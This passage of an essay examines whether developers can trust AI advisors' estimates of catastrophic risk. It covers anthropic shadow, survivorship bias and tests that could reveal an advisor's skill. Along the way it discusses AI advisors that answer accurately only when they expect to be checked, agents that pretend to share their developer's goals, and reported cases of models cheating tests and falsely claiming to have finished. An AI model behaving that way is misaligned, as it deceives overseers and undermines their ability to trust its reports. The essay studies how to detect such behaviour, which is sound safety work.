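"Probing the Improbable" applied its formula for the risk of flawed safety arguments to the Large Hadron Collider. If the most people would accept was 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and in the paper's view nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without a catastrophe, but that would have been very likely even at a thousand times the acceptable risk.

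### Records that a catastrophe would have ended

The collider reports relied partly on a record of survival. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce, without destroying them. In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that nobody could live on a planet destroyed by such a collision, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw in the RHIC's safety case that nobody had noticed during five years of operation.

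Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, argue that the historical record makes any catastrophe that can wipe out its observers look rarer than it is. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. In a period that life survives, the chance that there was an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

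Survivors who took the eruption rate from their geological record would apparently underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the survivors' own survival is also evidence. Suppose they find two eruptions in 22 periods, or 1 in 11. If they take their survival for granted, this count is about 15 times as likely at a true rate of 1 in 2 as at 1 in 11. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely at the lower rate. The two pieces of evidence together favour 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1, so the observed rate was a good guide to the true one.

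The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence, given that they couldn't have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here, and who can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence. Someone on Earth may know all the same facts, differing only in knowing that they are the human and not the Martian, and that doesn't seem relevant to the risk from volcanoes. The argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist, which Thomas admits is controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, but allows a high chance that the argument has missed something.

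Thomas's reply seems right. If it is, Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the RHIC report was mistaken, which supports the point about fallible arguments almost as well as a correct objection would.

For AI, whether survival should count in full as evidence matters less than ordinary survivorship bias, because 1,000 deployments without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a risk of 1 in 10,000 either way. Suppose 20 developers each make 1,000 deployments, each deployment has a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe puts a developer out of business. About seven developers will remain, with 7,000 catastrophe-free deployments in total. Applying the rule of three to their records gives an upper bound of about 0.04%, less than half the true risk of 0.1%. Someone who had followed all 20 developers from the start would have counted about 13 catastrophes. The same bias affects advisors'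 records if developers stop using any advisor that missed a disaster and then compare only those that remain.

### Reasons to expect general skill

The 20% prior for general skill may be too low. An advisor that uses the same knowledge of AI systems to estimate the risk of minor incidents and of catastrophes should tend to be good at both or bad at both. Simulations provide some evidence for this. Across nine tasks in three simulators, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between models' overall scores and their general capability. In the city game, capability correlated almost as strongly with accuracy on rare events (0.75) as on ordinary ones (0.80). But in the strategy game, the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.18.

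Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, argues that developers can train this kind of general judgment. People would grade AI agents on how they handle evidence and whether they notice important uncertainties. The agents would answer questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Several agents trained in slightly different ways would then form a "parliament of advisors", which could do the equivalent of many months of research and debate before answering a question such as whether to release a model.

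Before deferring to these agents, the developer would test them on data held out of their training, for example everything after 2020, to see whether they make superhuman forecasts and rediscover important research results. Clymer also argues that AI systems whose abilities don't generalise to complex tasks aren't yet catastrophically dangerous, so a developer facing real danger should expect those abilities to generalise. It is harder to tell whether the agents will report what they find, and Clymer accepts that the plan fails if they are seriously misaligned, for instance if they are only pretending to share their developer's goals.

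A critic in the comments on Clymer's essay says the tests would work only if an agent couldn't tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate. This is the problem of the selective advisor. Hiding the difference from the agent might mean withholding so much knowledge that the agent becomes useless for research.

Developers can also inspect an advisor's reasoning. Suppose the advisor reaches 1 in 10,000 by multiplying a 1% chance that an agent escapes, a 10% chance that the alarm fails, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if both happen. The developer can check the escape and alarm figures against incidents and tests. If those figures are right, the risk from this sequence can't exceed 1 in 1,000, even if every such escape ends in catastrophe. The developer can accept that bound without trusting the advisor's judgment about catastrophes, but still has to rely on the advisor having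 thought of the right sequences, which was also the weak point of precursor analysis.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the system. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned against launching Challenger also lacked large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, and doing nothing also has risks. A human panel has no record on AI catastrophes, and the forecasting tournament gave little reason to think its most accurate participants were right about extinction. Clymer therefore asks only that AI advisors reach better conclusions than people would without them. An advisor with 40% trust might meet that standard, but the release could still be too dangerous.

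### Convincing but wrong

The strongest case against relying on general skill comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which considers AI agents that study whether the next generation of agents is safe and summarise the evidence as a probability. The paper argues that these agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong assessment even if they are honest.

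Their argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. If people reward answers that look right to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. A human report with ten obvious errors and one subtle error would have about 1.9 left after review. An AI report with one obvious error and three subtle ones would have about 2.8 left. The reviewer would find about nine errors in the human report and only about one in the AI report, so the AI report would look much cleaner despite having more errors left.

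To show how combining evidence can go wrong, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a system is safe but share an unrecognised assumption. As Ord and colleagues noted, multiple arguments can make a conclusion much more reliable, but only if they are independent. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, all three fail 1 time in 1,000. If 2 percentage points of each argument's 10% come from an assumption they share, all three fail about 1 time in 50. AI agents with the same weights and training data could share many assumptions without anyone noticing.

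Bowkis and colleagues don't think AI developers can count on experiments to correct their mistaken beliefs, because they might discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous system. In physics, by contrast, experiments eventually corrected the belief that light waves need a medium, the "luminiferous aether", to travel through. Bowkis and colleagues also cite signs that AI systems become less reliable as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but these failures are what one would expect if training had rewarded the appearance of success.

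This argument should move some probability from general skill to skill at minor incidents only. How much depends on the kind of judgment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic about empirical research because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Estimating how often an alarm fails is empirical work of this kind, but estimating what a much more capable system would do after escaping mostly is not.

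### Tests on which the hypotheses disagree

To get past the 40% ceiling, a developer needs tests on which the three skilled advisors would perform differently.

| Test | General skill | Minor incidents only | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| More minor incidents | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Rare events with known probabilities | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate, if it expects a check |
| Harms of rising severity | Stays accurate | Gets worse | Accurate as far as it expects checks |
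| The same question, apparently checkable and apparently not | Same answer | Same answer | Different answers |

Suppose general and selective advisors each have an 80% chance of passing a test on simulated rare events, and an advisor skilled only at minor incidents has a 20% chance. One pass raises the probability that the advisor has general skill from 40% to 64%, and the probability that it is selective from 10% to 16%. More passes can't raise the probability of general skill above 80%, because general and selective advisors pass at the same rate. If the advisor failed the first test instead, the probability of general skill would fall from 40% to 16%.

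So far, AI systems would not do well on such a test, since every model that Lee and colleagues tested overestimated rare events.

Testing an advisor's forecasts at rising levels of harm has the advantage of using real outcomes. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of test for any theory that also predicts smaller, more common disasters. Suppose an advisor's forecasts imply that 5% of deployments will do at least $100,000 of damage, 0.5% at least $1 million and 0.05% at least $10 million. Over 10,000 deployments, that means 500, 50 and 5 incidents. If the actual numbers are 510, 75 and 15, the advisor is accurate about small harms but increasingly underestimates large ones, and its estimate for harms of $1 billion deserves little trust. If all three forecasts hold up, the advisor is more likely to have general forecasting skill, at least for catastrophes that are larger versions of minor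 incidents.

Developers should also ask for an estimate of the size of the harm, because an advisor can err in opposite directions depending on how the question is asked. In the strategy game, models overestimated the probability of rare events but set the upper ends of their ranges too low. At the longest horizon, about 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles, when at most 25% should have. Lee and colleagues found the same failure in forecasts of historical measles cases in the US, which suggests that simulated tests can reveal some real weaknesses.

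Bowkis and colleagues propose other tests with known answers. Agents could try to reproduce research that was finished after their training data ends, or help non-experts with tasks that an expert can grade. They could also forecast groups of correlated events, which would test whether they know how often two safeguards fail together. Redwood Research suggests using unpublished conceptual research from AI safety organisations, since the agents can't have seen it.

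Redwood Research also proposes measuring how much an advisor's skill declines as tasks become harder to check. A developer could train several versions of the advisor with weaker or stronger supervision, then test them on tasks that the developer can still grade with great effort. If weaker supervision makes the answers much worse, the real advisor will probably do similarly worse on tasks that nobody can grade. If it makes little difference, the developer has more reason to extrapolate from the tasks it can grade to those it can't.

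To test the selective advisor, the developer has to vary what it believes about being checked. Redwood Research's most extreme suggestion is to build a fake world around the AI system and see whether its behaviour changes. This might be difficult with current models, which often suspect that they are being tested. An advisor that treats every question as a possible check would answer consistently, and would be harmless for as long as it kept doing so.

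Even an advisor that passes every test might be skilled only at things people can test. Bowkis and colleagues similarly say that nobody can directly measure how well skill carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. If a developer thinks that a quarter of the advisors that pass every test would still be wrong about real catastrophes, its trust in such an advisor can't exceed 75%. If the developer's fallback estimate, which it uses in case the advisor is wrong, is 1 in 1,000, then its overall risk estimate is at least 1 in 4,000, however low the advisor's estimate is.
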